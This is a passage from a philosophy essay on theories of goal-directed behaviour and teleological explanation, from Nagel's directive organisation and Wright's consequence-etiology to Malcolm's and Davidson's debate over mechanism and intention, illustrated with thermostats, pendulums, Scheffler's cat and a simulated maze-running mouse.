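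Nagel's own example is the water in a mammal's blood, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes as a system with two main parts. The muscles release water into the blood and the kidneys remove it, which keeps the blood at about 90% water. In an invented case, the muscles release 4 units an hour, the kidneys remove 4, and the blood is in state *G*. The muscles then start to release 6. If the kidneys went on removing 4, the blood would gain 2 units an hour and leave *G*, so this increase is a primary variation. If the kidneys speed up until they have removed the surplus and then hold at 6, the blood returns to *G*. Kidneys that can remove at most 10 units an hour can compensate only for releases up to 10. For Nagel, the wider this range is, the more directively organised the system is.

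The definition doesn't mention purposes or desires, and *t*₁ comes after *t*₀ only as any effect comes after its cause. Nagel concluded that a teleological explanation and its mechanistic equivalent differ in emphasis. The teleological explanation draws attention to where a process leads, and the mechanistic one to the conditions it starts from. On this view the goal is not an additional cause. A statement about the goal can still give information that a record of the kidneys over a single afternoon lacks, since it also covers all the disturbances that didn't occur but that the system would have compensated for.

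Bedau points out that treating plasticity and persistence as enough for having a goal has an awkward consequence for broken systems. The pointer machine with the faulty sensor settles at 16, because the sensor reads 20 there and the error is zero. It reaches 16 from any starting point and returns there after any push, so on this view its goal is 16. A repairer would say that its goal is 20 and that a fault makes it miss.

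### The pendulum

When wind pushes a hanging weight aside, the weight swings back and forth, a little less far each time, until it comes to rest at its lowest point. It does this from either side and again after the next gust. The pendulum is therefore both plastic and persistent, as is a marble in a bowl, but few people think that either object has a goal. Taylor brought up the pendulum in 1950, and Nagel discussed it in 1961.

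A test based only on the numbers can't exclude the pendulum. In thick oil, a pendulum can creep back to its lowest point without swinging. If its distance from that point halves every second, it goes from 10 centimetres to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. These are also the errors of the pointer machine with *k* = 0.5. If the machine has a goal and the pendulum doesn't, the difference must lie in how each produces the series.

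Nagel responded by adding a condition on the mechanism. The variables that control a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of another at the same moment. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms spreads as the engine speeds up and so reduces the supply of steam. If the governor is unhooked, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects them. In a pendulum, the variables are not independent, because the displacement fixes the force that pulls the weight back. On the surface of the Earth, the pull toward the lowest point on a one-kilogram weight held ten degrees from the vertical is always about 1.7 newtons.

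Bedau replies that it is unclear which variables have to be independent, and that every way of specifying them gives the wrong results. If any two will do, a weight on a rubber band qualifies, since the length of the band changes with the temperature, which is independent of gravity. If there must be two independent forces that restore the system, the weight on the band still qualifies when it is made of steel and has a magnet under it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water and not to one another.

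It seems more natural to require that the disturbance be independent of the correction. That excludes the pendulum, but also every working governor, which is useful only because its correction depends on the disturbance. Nagel therefore revised the condition in the 1970s to require that the two be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau objects that the marble meets this condition too. If the bowl is smashed, a push on the marble no longer produces a force that returns it, so the balance was due to the system's structure and not just to laws of nature.

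This objection is weaker than the others because a marble without a bowl has no restoring force that could vary independently, whereas an unhooked governor still has arms that can spread. A weight attached to a spring on a smooth table is a better example. If the spring is unhooked, its stretch and the weight's position can vary independently. Once it is reattached, the spring pulls the weight back to one place whenever someone moves it. Nagel describes the governor in the same way, but a weight on a spring seems no more goal-directed than a pendulum.

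Negative feedback may be a better criterion for goal-directed behaviour. Tugby thinks that it clearly rules out pendulums and marbles, because a feedback system has something like a sensor and adjusts its output to what the sensor detects. But the word "feedback" alone doesn't exclude them. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it, indirectly, to oppose whatever it is doing. A rising pendulum also produces an effect, its own displacement, that opposes the rise. The paraphrase therefore excludes pendulums only if "indirectly" does, and Bedau doubts that it can. He imagines a pendulum whose motion has very indirect causes but which is still only a pendulum. It has a steel weight on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a device ties the temperature of the band to the number of vehicles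 on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau himself proposes that such systems lack a goal when their behaviour is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a steady engine is good for the people who use it. If a creature had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would serve an end. Bedau concludes from this that value is at least part of what the pendulum lacks. The example seems to show less, because the marble is now part of a creature that has goals, and most people would say that the marble has acquired a function rather than a goal of its own.

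The proposal also fits machines rather badly. A pointer machine left running in an abandoned building still corrects toward 20, though it does nobody any good. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon with its unintended victims may be of value to no one, yet it is hard to deny that it is directed at them. Bedau could insist that such machines only behave *as if* they had goals, but then his theory no longer explains the behaviour that people wanted the word "goal" to describe.

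One could also accept that the pendulum is goal-directed to a small degree. Tugby wonders why Nagel didn't do this, since Nagel already held that directive organisation comes in degrees. A marble rolls back only if it is still inside the bowl, while a homing missile can follow a target across the sky. Nagel's reason, which Bedau quotes, was that the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous. But the term would not be superfluous if the degrees were informative, just as "warm" is a useful word although everything has a temperature. The problem is that a scale based on the range of disturbances a system can recover from could easily rank a pendulum above a thermostat. A good pendulum recovers from pushes of very different strengths and from every side, while a cheap thermostat may fail as soon as someone opens a window.

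### Scheffler's cat

The theories of plasticity and persistence all start from successful behaviour, so it is unclear what they imply about behaviour that fails. Israel Scheffler raised this objection in 1959 and again in 1963, mainly against Braithwaite. In his example, a cat crouches at an empty mousehole and catches nothing, so the goal of its crouching can't be the outcome it reaches. As Tugby explains, Scheffler thought Braithwaite could ascribe a goal only by looking at the conditions in which similar behaviour had occurred in the past. If the cat had caught mice by crouching at this hole before, one could say that it was crouching for a mouse this time too.

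That works for an occasional failure, but not for a kind of behaviour that has never succeeded, such as the search for an element that doesn't exist or the swings of the pointer with *k* = 2.5. Tugby asks how a system that always misses its goal would then differ from a system that has no goal.

Scheffler considered what would happen if Braithwaite dropped the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal. The cat's crouch would then count as directed at a mouse if it would lead to one in some *possible* surroundings, such as those in which a mouse is about to come out. But in other possible surroundings a bowl of cream is within reach, and the cat would get the cream. By this standard the crouch is directed at cream as much as at a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. If only patterns of behaviour make a goal statement true, and the pattern fits both goals, there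 seems to be no fact about which one the cat has, rather than just too little evidence for an observer to tell. Later philosophers tried to repair the theory by restricting which hypothetical conditions count.

The pointer machine has the same difficulty in a form that can be calculated. Suppose an observer sees the pointer move from 10 to 15 before somebody cuts the power. If the machine follows the formula, *k*(*g* − 10) must be 5. A setting of 20 with *k* = 0.5 fits, but so does 15 with *k* = 1, 30 with *k* = 0.25, or 12 with *k* = 2.5. If *k* can take any value, every setting except 10 fits. For settings below 10, *k* is negative and the machine is moving away from its setting.

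A further move would settle the matter. Each move is 1 − *k* times the one before, so moves of 5 and 2.5 give *k* = 0.5 and a setting of 20. Moves of 25 and −37.5 give *k* = 2.5 and the same setting, although that pointer never comes to rest there. An observer can therefore work out a goal from behaviour that always fails, but only by knowing beforehand that the machine follows this formula. That is a fact about the machine's mechanism, and it can't be learned from the machine's successes, since there are none. Nobody has such a formula for the cat. One could say that the cat wanted a mouse and not cream, but that brings back the desires that Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to do without.

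## Behaviour that occurs because it tends to bring about its goal, 1964 to 1983

Scheffler's cat crouches in the same way whether it is after a mouse or a bowl of cream, so the crouch alone can't show which goal it has, but the reason for the crouch might. If the cat is crouching because crouching at mouseholes tends to get it mice, its goal is a mouse, even if this hole is empty and there is cream within reach. Charles Taylor in 1964 and Larry Wright in 1972 based their accounts of goals on this kind of explanation. Neither account requires first establishing that the cat has a desire.

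### Taylor's teleological laws

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who argued with Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950) set out the form of a teleological law in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Under such a law, a behaviour *B* occurs whenever the state of the system and its surroundings makes *B* necessary for a result *G*. Suppose the mouse in the maze is at a junction where the right-hand passage is a dead end and the left-hand one leads to the cheese. The mouse must turn left to get the cheese, so if the program obeys a law of this form, it does.

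Taylor's law, like the rule "whenever left is the way to the cheese, the mouse turns left", refers only to the present, so it needs no future cause. It also isn't circular, because an observer can work out that a left turn is required before seeing whether the mouse makes one, and so the law could turn out to be false. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who credits the idea to Taylor, calls the condition an "instrumental property" of the organism. At a given moment, the organism's structure and situation are such that if it does *B*, *G* will follow.

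A Humean could accept such a law as a true regularity, but Taylor thought it might also be basic, meaning that no deeper law explains it. A teleological law singles out one result, which will come about unless something interferes. Taylor contrasted this with Newton's principle of inertia, which doesn't single out any direction in which bodies naturally move. If a teleological law is basic, we need a special explanation only when the system misses the result.

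This made teleological laws rivals to mechanistic ones. In Perry's heated house, for instance, the furnace comes on most days whenever that is required for a temperature of 20 degrees. Suppose it comes on because a metal strip in the thermostat bends as it cools and closes a switch. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the strip, the furnace stays off even when the house is freezing. The law about the strip explains both the furnace's usual behaviour and this failure, so the law about 20 degrees isn't basic, and by Taylor's standard the house is a mechanical system.

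Taylor argued that the mechanistic laws of behaviourist psychology had been less successful at explaining distinctively human behaviour, though he thought the question was empirical and the evidence could not yet settle it. Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism*, used Taylor's analysis to dispute the charge that all behaviourist research is mechanistic. B. F. Skinner had studied behaviour that changes with its consequences and claimed that such behaviour is the field of purpose. Ringen argued that Taylor's account of goals gives this claim some, though fairly limited, support.

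### The exchange with Noble

The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that any law of Taylor's form has a non-teleological equivalent. If a left turn is required in one maze and not in another, the two must differ physically. One can therefore list all the physical states in which a left turn is required and replace the teleological law with "the mouse turns left in every state on the list". The new law predicts the same turns without referring to what they are required for. Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls that Taylor's defence of teleology seemed to need a difference of state at a higher level without any matching difference at a lower one, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

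Taylor replied the same year that there could be no physical gap. But suppose a scientist pairs a series of behavioural states with a series of neural states. The scientist might find that only the behavioural series shows a pattern that could count as an explanation. The mazes on the left-turn list, for example, may share no arrangement of pixels, only the fact that left is the way to the cheese. Someone who has studied half of the list could then complete the other half by looking for the cheese, but not by looking for a pattern in the pixels.

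Noble countered that on this view the validity of teleological explanation is a conceptual issue, not an empirical one, because both sides could agree on every pair of states and still disagree about what counts as an explanation. This seems only half right, because scientists can discover whether the lower-level series has a pattern of its own. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett gives the example of a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We can plausibly suppose that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. Then we learn that one fairly simple mechanism ties the tongue's movement to the fly's position. Bennett expects thoughtful people to take this as evidence against the explanation by wants and thoughts. If he is right, a discovery about the lower level can defeat a goal statement. It would also defeat the claim that the pointer machine has a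 goal, at least if the claim implies wants and thoughts, since one line of arithmetic controls every move of the pointer.

Noble now thinks that Taylor was right. One of Noble's examples is the squid's giant nerve fibre, which helps the animal escape predators by jet propulsion. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for work that included a mathematical model of the impulse in this fibre. J. Z. Young, who had discovered the fibre, remarked that the award was a bit like giving the prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Someone could understand the whole model of how the impulse travels without knowing that the fibre helps the squid escape.

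Noble also offers a biological argument that Taylor didn't have. Molecules move at random, so the order that an explanation of behaviour needs can appear only at higher levels, which constrain the molecules. When a cell copies its DNA, its protein machinery cuts the error rate from about 1 in 10⁴ to about 1 in 10¹⁰. Noble concludes that the higher level is a cause. A critic could answer that the protein machinery is also made of molecules, so some molecules are constraining others. The argument also doesn't apply well to the maze program, whose multiplications involve no randomness for a higher level to constrain. Taylor's 1967 reply doesn't depend on randomness, and it applies to a program as well as to a squid.

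It may also be a mistake to treat the two kinds of explanation as rivals. Noble quotes the philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who found it increasingly hard to think of real cases in which an explanation that uses intentions competes with one that doesn't. She suspected that people who give the two kinds of explanation are usually puzzled by different things. Her view fits the squid better than it fits Taylor's basic laws, because a law can't be basic if there is a deeper law behind it.

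### Wright's formula

The old controversy between mechanists and vitalists had left empiricist philosophers, as Wright put it in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, with "an almost paranoid suspicion of teleological concepts". He wanted to show that teleological explanations need nothing an empiricist should object to. His analysis appeared in 1972 in a paper called "Explanation and Teleology", and again in his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976). It starts from Taylor's law and changes it:

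*S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

(i) *B* tends to bring about *G*, and

(ii) *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

One change replaces "is required for" with "tends to bring about". If two equally short routes lead to the cheese, neither a left nor a right turn is required for reaching it, but both tend to bring it about. The other change replaces a law covering every occasion with a claim that the behaviour occurs on a particular occasion because it tends to bring about the goal. If a program makes the mouse go the wrong way one time in ten, its behaviour doesn't fit Taylor's law, but on the other nine occasions the mouse may still be turning left for the sake of the cheese.

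Clause (i) requires only that such turns tend to lead to the cheese, so it remains true even if an experimenter deletes the cheese a moment after this turn. Under clause (ii), the turn occurs because of this tendency. Wright called such a causal history a "consequence-etiology", since an etiology is an account of how something came about, and here the account includes what the behaviour tends to result in. His 1973 paper "Functions" analysed functions in a similar way. The function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there, and *X* is there because it does *Z*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

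Clause (ii) excludes side effects. The left turn tends to use electricity at least as reliably as it tends to lead to cheese, so it satisfies clause (i) for both. But using electricity isn't why the mouse turns left, since nothing in the program or its training responded to the electricity that different moves use. The clause also deals with the pendulum better than Nagel's independence condition did. A swing back toward the lowest point normally tends to bring the weight there. If a nail blocks its path, the swing no longer has that tendency, but gravity still starts the weight off in the same direction. The swing therefore doesn't seem to occur *because* it tends to bring the weight to the lowest point.

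Clause (ii) also does not make a later event cause an earlier one. It refers to the tendency of left turns to lead to cheese, which they have whether or not the mouse ever gets there. The "because" is meant in its ordinary sense. On Wright's view, the tendency brings about the behaviour through a causal process that people can observe and test, like most others in science. Cartwright (1986), in *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation*, objected that anyone who takes teleology seriously should count this as a weakness, because the formula reduces teleology to efficient causes and "The teleology is lost". But Spinoza's preface had already reduced the purpose of a house to the builder's desire, and the explanation was still informative. If an ordinary causal process can distinguish the cheese from the electricity, the formula keeps at least that part of what people want from a goal statement.

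### Three readings of "tends"

Douglas Porpora complained in 1980 that Wright's formula was ambiguous. Ringen (1985), in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, defended the ambiguity because it lets the formula accommodate some counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. The word "tends" alone can refer to a past frequency, a probability in given conditions, or a standing disposition, which usually agree but can differ.

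Suppose a delivery robot presses a plate on the wall to get through a motorised door. Nobody has pressed the plate before the robot's first day. Over the following months the robot presses it 100 times, and the door opens every time except the ten times when somebody has wedged it shut. On one later day, the door is wedged shut again. On another, the motor is disconnected, but a technician watching through a camera pulls the door open whenever the robot presses the plate.

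| Situation | Past frequency of success | Probability that this press works | Disposition of the plate to open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press, door in order | None yet | Close to 1 | Present |
| Door wedged shut | 90 out of 100 | 0 | Present, but blocked |
| Motor disconnected, technician helps | About 90 out of 100 | Close to 1 | Absent |

In all three situations, it seems right to say that the robot presses the plate to get through the door. But on each reading of "tends", clause (i) is not true in one of them.

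The philosopher Ruth Millikan defended the past-frequency reading. Koons (1998) reports in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* that she argued clause (ii) makes sense only if it refers explicitly to the past, so that the present *B* occurs because past instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. Wright rejected the change. Koons points out that a historical account has odd results for functions. If he designs a widget that does its task just as he planned, it still has no function until its success leads people to make more widgets. The useless eyes of cave fish, however, keep the function of seeing for ever. Applied to goals, the account implies that the robot's first press has no goal, which would be hard to believe if the robot had worked out from the building's plans what the plate does.

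The probability reading depends on which conditions one includes. Going by the 100 presses, the probability that a press opens the door is 0.9, but it is 0 if someone has wedged the door and 1 if nobody has. If one includes every detail that makes a difference, every press that fails had a probability of 0. No failed press then tended to open the door, so the formula no longer allows for failure. To avoid this, the conditions have to leave out whatever made the attempt fail. A natural proposal is to include only what the robot can detect, which excludes a hidden wedge. But then what the behaviour "tends" to do depends partly on the robot's information, which isn't part of Wright's formula.

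The plate still has a disposition to open the door when the door is wedged, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. The technician is a harder case. If the technician counts as part of the door, the plate still has the disposition to open it, but it is then unclear what else counts as part of the door. A Humean, who explains a glass's fragility by what has happened to similar glasses, would also reduce the plate's disposition back to a frequency.

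### How a tendency could cause a movement

Clause (ii) treats a tendency as a cause, but on Hume's account causes are events, and tendencies aren't events. This isn't a serious objection by itself, since people often cite standing facts in causal explanations. If a bridge collapses under a lorry because its steel is brittle, the brittleness isn't an event, yet a tougher bridge would have held. The harder problem is that the steel is already brittle when the lorry arrives, whereas the tendency to lead to cheese belongs to the turn, and there is no turn until the mouse has turned. The turn may therefore seem to have to happen first and then cause itself.

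Minton (1975) published an early discussion of Wright's and Taylor's views in the same journal as Wright's paper. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, argued that Wright had not removed the threat of reverse causation for non-human behaviour. In human action, a belief about the result can come before the movement, but it is less obvious what could come before it in an insect or a machine.

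The best reply is to describe the tendency without referring to this particular turn. Before the mouse moves, it is already true that a left turn here would lead to the cheese. This is Bennett's instrumental property, and it belongs to the mouse in its surroundings, not to a future event. Koons prefers a still more general fact, that *X*s tend to bring about *Z*, which he takes to be a timeless truth about causes and chances in the world. This was true before the turn, so citing it to explain the turn doesn't put a cause after its effect.

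This seems to answer the charge of reverse causation, but it does not answer Millikan's complaint, which Koons quotes, that Wright doesn't explain how a mere truth about what *B* does now could make anything happen now. Koons answers that timeless facts can enter into causal explanations, and he develops a formal theory of "higher-order causation", in which the causal connection between *B* and *G* is one of the causes of *B*. The theory uses partial descriptions of the world, called situations, which may leave some facts open, including facts about chances. It can therefore represent the difference that a causal law makes to what happens.

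A timeless fact can't be the whole cause, however. Left turns at this junction had the same tendency before the mouse reached it, so something else must explain why the mouse turns now. Koons could reply that brittleness also needs a trigger, such as a lorry, but a trigger isn't enough. Suppose that someone replaces the trained program with one that chooses moves at random. Left turns still lead to the cheese, but if the mouse now turns left, it does so by luck. Clause (ii) is true of the trained program and false of the random one only if the trained program has a causal link that the random one lacks. A belief about the way to the cheese would be such a link, and so would learning, in which the results of earlier turns changed the weights.

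### Mistaken beliefs and impossible goals

Suppose a woman in a lift presses a "close doors" button that isn't connected to anything. She presses it to close the doors, but pressing it has no tendency to close them, so clause (i) is false. Now suppose a second woman with the same beliefs presses a working button in the next lift. It would be odd if the two women had pressed their buttons for different reasons. The second press does tend to close the doors, but the woman's belief seems to explain why she pressed the button, and she would have the same belief if the button were disconnected.

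Nissen concludes that intentional human action in general has no consequence-etiology. Wright had treated talk of goals in animals and machines as a metaphorical extension of talk about human action, in which the consequence-etiology carries over. Nissen argues that if human action lacks this feature, it can't carry over. He adds that there is evidence against Wright's assumption that the words lose their reference to purpose when people extend them in this way.

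A defender of Wright can reply that the woman has a false belief about this button because buttons of its kind usually work. The tendency of such presses to close lift doors produced her belief, which led her to press the button. This reply covers many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't cover a man who presses a picture of a button because a friend has told him, as a joke, that it closes the doors, since pressing pictures has never closed any doors. The point about metaphor is less damaging. How people came to apply the word "goal" to missiles is a question about the history of language, and a missile could fit Wright's formula even if human action didn't.

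One could instead change the formula so that *S* does *B* because *S* believes that *B* will bring about *G*. In Bennett's similar version, a system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. This version handles both lifts and the joke, but it is nearly the same as Ducasse's theory of the 1920s and no easier to apply to a maze program. Ringen, who defended Wright against Porpora, also noticed that the common-sense response to some of the counterexamples suggests a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires. If the connection is that close, a machine that merely responds to what its moves tend to bring about may have no goals in the ordinary sense.

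Impossible goals are a related problem. Nobody can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837, but people have spent years trying. No arc they draw tends to bring about the result, since nothing could. Going back to Taylor's "required for" helps in a few cases. A child who wants to stand at the end of a rainbow has to walk toward it, even though walking won't get the child there. But Nissen's objection concerns *unrequired* behaviour directed at impossible goals, and most efforts at the angle problem are of this kind, since an impossible construction doesn't require any particular arc.

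A better reply is to describe the behaviour and the goal more broadly. Trying out constructions with a compass and ruler does tend to solve geometrical problems, and the person may be trying them out for that reason. If an experimenter seals the cheese behind walls, no move tends to bring the mouse to it in this maze, but a left turn may belong to a kind of move that leads to cheese in mazes generally. But someone has to choose the kinds. If the behaviour is "crouching near a hole" and the outcome is "getting food", the description covers mice and cream equally well, and Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals returns. Clause (ii) can rule out some of these descriptions, but only for someone who already knows which tendency affected the behaviour.

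### Cohen's consequence laws and Elster's demand for a mechanism

Social scientists had the same problem with institutions. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended what he called consequence laws. In simplified form, such a law is that if an event of type *E* would bring about an event of type *F*, then an event of type *E* occurs. For example, in an industry where larger factories would make goods more cheaply, factories become larger. The condition is a present fact about what growth *would* do, so the later fall in costs doesn't cause the growth. Cohen's device is the same as Taylor's, except that the event must be enough to bring about the result rather than required for it.

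Cohen accepted that some mechanism must underlie a true consequence law. For example, managers may see that larger factories are cheaper and build them, or competition may drive small factories out of business. But he held that one can have good evidence for the explanation before knowing which mechanism is responsible. A naturalist before Darwin could have had reason to think that animals have certain features because they are useful, without knowing how usefulness could produce those features.

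The social theorist Jon Elster thought this too generous. He argued that the unintended benefits of a social practice explain it only if they help to keep it going through a causal feedback loop. One reason is that a third factor may produce the correlation. Suppose some industries use heavy machines, which need large halls and are also cheaper to run side by side. Factories would then be large in just those industries where size cuts costs. But the owners may have built large halls only because the machines wouldn't fit into small ones.

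The maze is a clearer example. While the cheese always lies in the top-right corner, the consequence law "if a left turn would lead to the cheese, the mouse turns left" may hold without exception, but perhaps only because the program steers the mouse to the corner where the designers put the cheese. Cohen's side can fairly reply that we can test the law by moving the cheese. When Langosco and colleagues did so, the mouse went past the cheese to the corner. That result was enough to reject the law, so one can identify a false consequence law without knowing how the network works. But even if the mouse had followed the cheese to its new places, the law would not have explained how the position of the cheese affected the turns. Elster was right that this is a gap in the explanation, although it isn't a reason to think that the explanation is false.

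But a feedback loop fills the gap too easily. Koons describes ice that keeps a crack in a rock open, which in turn allows the ice to remain. The ice is there because of what it tends to bring about, and the mechanism is easy to understand, but few people would say the ice is there *for the sake of* an open crack. Fast water that keeps its own channel free of silt is a similar case. Elster's requirement of a benefit would exclude both cases. So would the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's proposed addition to Wright's formula, which requires the result to contribute to the organism's well-being. Koons supports Woodfield with a case from Alvin Plantinga, in which a cruel regime breeds a hated minority for a gene that makes seeing painful and nearly impossible. The gene is common because it damages sight, yet it would be odd to call damaging sight its function.

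Koons tries to keep Wright's formula and use it to explain well-being. On his definition, a thing has proper functions if the features that satisfy Wright's condition mostly support one another, and if things of that kind exist partly because of this mutual support. Ice has no such set of features, whereas a bird's wings, eyes and heart help each other to work. Koons thinks the definition covers artefacts as well as organisms. That is plausible for a steam engine, whose makers chose the governor and the boiler to work together. It is less clear how to apply the definition to a network that learned to steer a mouse to the corner, because nobody chose its weights one by one, and steering the mouse there may support nothing else that the network does.

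## Whether a complete mechanism leaves room for goals, from 1963

Elster asked for the mechanism behind an explanation by outcomes. The invented maze program presents the reverse difficulty, because its programmer can already state the whole mechanism. The pixels, the weights and the rule of taking the highest score determine every move, so someone who does the calculation can predict the left turn without thinking of the cheese as a goal. Given this, the statement "it turned left to get the cheese" could be false, true but uninformative, or true and informative about something the calculation doesn't make clear.

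### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete mechanism would make goal explanations false. He imagined a theory of the nervous system that explains every movement of a human body except those that outside forces produce. Its laws have the form "whenever an organism of structure *S* is in state *q*, it makes movement *m*", and none of them mentions a desire or a purpose. Now a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, which the wind has blown onto the roof. Malcolm's argument about him runs roughly as follows:

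1. Earlier states of the man's nervous system are sufficient for every movement he makes on the ladder.
2. The laws that connect those states with his movements don't mention intentions.
3. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
4. If one thing causes another, the other would not have happened without it.
5. So his intention didn't cause his movements, and "to get his hat" doesn't explain them.

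Malcolm also rejected the compromise that goal explanations are true but less basic. If going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells, the law about cells is more basic than the law about meals. Malcolm thought that goal explanations couldn't depend on neural laws in this way. If a man wants his hat, believes that he has to climb a ladder to get it, and nothing deters or prevents him, he climbs. If he stayed on the ground, we would deny that he wanted the hat. For Malcolm this principle is true because of what "wants" means, so no discovery about nerves could refute it. A complete neural theory could show only that the principle never applies, because nobody wants anything.

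Anyone who asserts that conclusion contradicts it by doing so, since asserting is an intentional act. Malcolm therefore held that nobody can consistently assert mechanism, although it might be true. A maze program doesn't assert anything, so this paradox doesn't exempt it from his argument. We also already have the kind of complete theory for the program that Malcolm only imagined for people. If his argument works, it would be false to say that any such program turned left in order to get the cheese.

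The argument seems to go wrong in step 3, where it infers that the man would have climbed without the intention. A sufficient cause guarantees its effect when it is present, but it might not have been present if something else had been different. Suppose that having the cheese as a goal means having weights that make the mouse follow the cheese. Without that goal, the program would have had different weights, and the mouse might have turned right.

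Malcolm considered a version of this reply that treats the intention as identical with a neural condition. He objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain, and that nobody had explained how two such different properties could be one. But the reply doesn't depend on the two being identical. A crowd isn't identical with the particular people in it, since it survives when one of them goes home, but you can't remove the crowd while all those people stay where they are.

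Malcolm's example of a door illustrates a real rival cause. A man turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor opens the door. The motor would have opened it whatever he did with the knob, so the man didn't open it. Nerve impulses would be a rival cause to his intention in the same way only if they would have occurred without it, and Malcolm's premises don't establish that. In a postscript he admitted that he had not really proved the two explanations incompatible, and hoped that his paper would provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility.

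### Davidson and the reason why

Donald Davidson had published one such defence in 1963, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out its two main claims. A person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and the reason causes the action. For instance, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, but he has no such desire and belief about alerting the burglar.

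This is close to Ducasse's theory of the 1920s, but Davidson had a new argument for bringing in causes. Suppose a woman who walks to work wants both to get exercise and to save the bus fare. Both reasons make the walk sensible, but she may have walked only because of the fare. An account that mentions only what makes the walk sensible can't distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Davidson's answer is that only the wish to save money caused the walk, and he saw no good alternative.

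He also answered the argument that a desire can't cause an action because wanting and acting are linked in meaning. One event causes another no matter how we describe them, though the description can make the causal statement true by definition. "Whatever melted the ice melted it" is trivially true, but if the sun melted the ice, the sun was still a cause. So the principle about the man and his hat can be true by definition even though his desire causes his climb. In 1970 Davidson added that the same event can have both a mental and a physical description, with strict laws only for the physical. On that view, the neural explanation and the explanation that he wanted his hat can both identify the cause of the climb.

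A desire and a belief can also cause a matching movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. Similarly, a robot's calculation of how to drop a tray could overload its power supply and cause its gripper to open. Speaks reports the suggestion that a simple action needs continued guidance as well as the right cause. This requirement would exclude both cases. For machines at least, it also brings back the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues had made central to purpose.

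### Goals without causes

Scott Sehon accepts that people act for goals but denies that acting for a goal is a matter of causes. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon argues that physical science could absorb everyday explanations of action if they were causal, but that it can't. Stoutland objects that many of these explanations are causal, but in a different sense from those of physical science.

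Sehon's view would make Malcolm's collision impossible, because the two kinds of explanation would serve different purposes. But it then needs another way to determine which goal an action had. According to a review of his 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon considers whether the behaviour is appropriate to the goal given the agent's situation and state of mind, whether the goal is of value to the agent, and whether the right counterfactuals hold. For example, if a woman is doing *B* in order to achieve *G*, then, other things equal, she would have done *C* instead if *G* had required *C*. One can test whether a similar counterfactual holds for a maze program by moving the cheese, but it is much less clear what it would mean for cheese to be of value to the program.

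The review presses Davidson's challenge with the example of Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Sehon would ask what Joe would have done in other circumstances. If he would still have turned up the radio while his wife was out shopping, that suggests he wanted to scare the cat. But perhaps he did it to annoy his wife, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out. Sehon says that facts about goals ground the counterfactuals and need no further ground themselves. If so, the counterfactuals can't be what makes it true that Joe had one goal rather than the other.

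A program can be in Joe's position. Suppose a programmer gives a simulated mouse two rules: head for the cheese if there is any in the picture, and otherwise head for the top-right corner. The cheese is in that corner, and the mouse turns left. It would have turned left without the cheese too, but a log of the run shows that the cheese rule caused this turn, which is the kind of causal fact Davidson wanted.

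A trained network may have no separate rules. For example, "left" might get 3 points from a part that responds to the cheese and 2 from a part that favours the corner, while "right" gets 1. Either part alone would have been enough to produce the left turn. It would be a mistake to insist on one reason for the turn, but the causal account can still include both contributions.

Alfred Mele's example, which uses the same ladder and hat as Malcolm's, raises a different problem for Sehon. Martians read Norm's mind and learn that he intends to climb the ladder. They paralyse him and use electrical jolts to move his limbs up the rungs, ready to release him if he shows signs of changing his mind. Norm's movements fit his goals perfectly, so on Sehon's account he is acting. Sehon accepts this, partly because we would hold Norm responsible if he had been about to shoot someone. He compares Norm with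 Jane, whose paralysed finger moves because a device detects what she is about to do and relays it to the finger.

The cases seem different because Jane's device replaces a damaged nerve and carries out whatever she decides, whereas the Martians move Norm to suit their own plan and stop if he disagrees. If this difference is why we hesitate over Norm, then how the movement came about matters after all.

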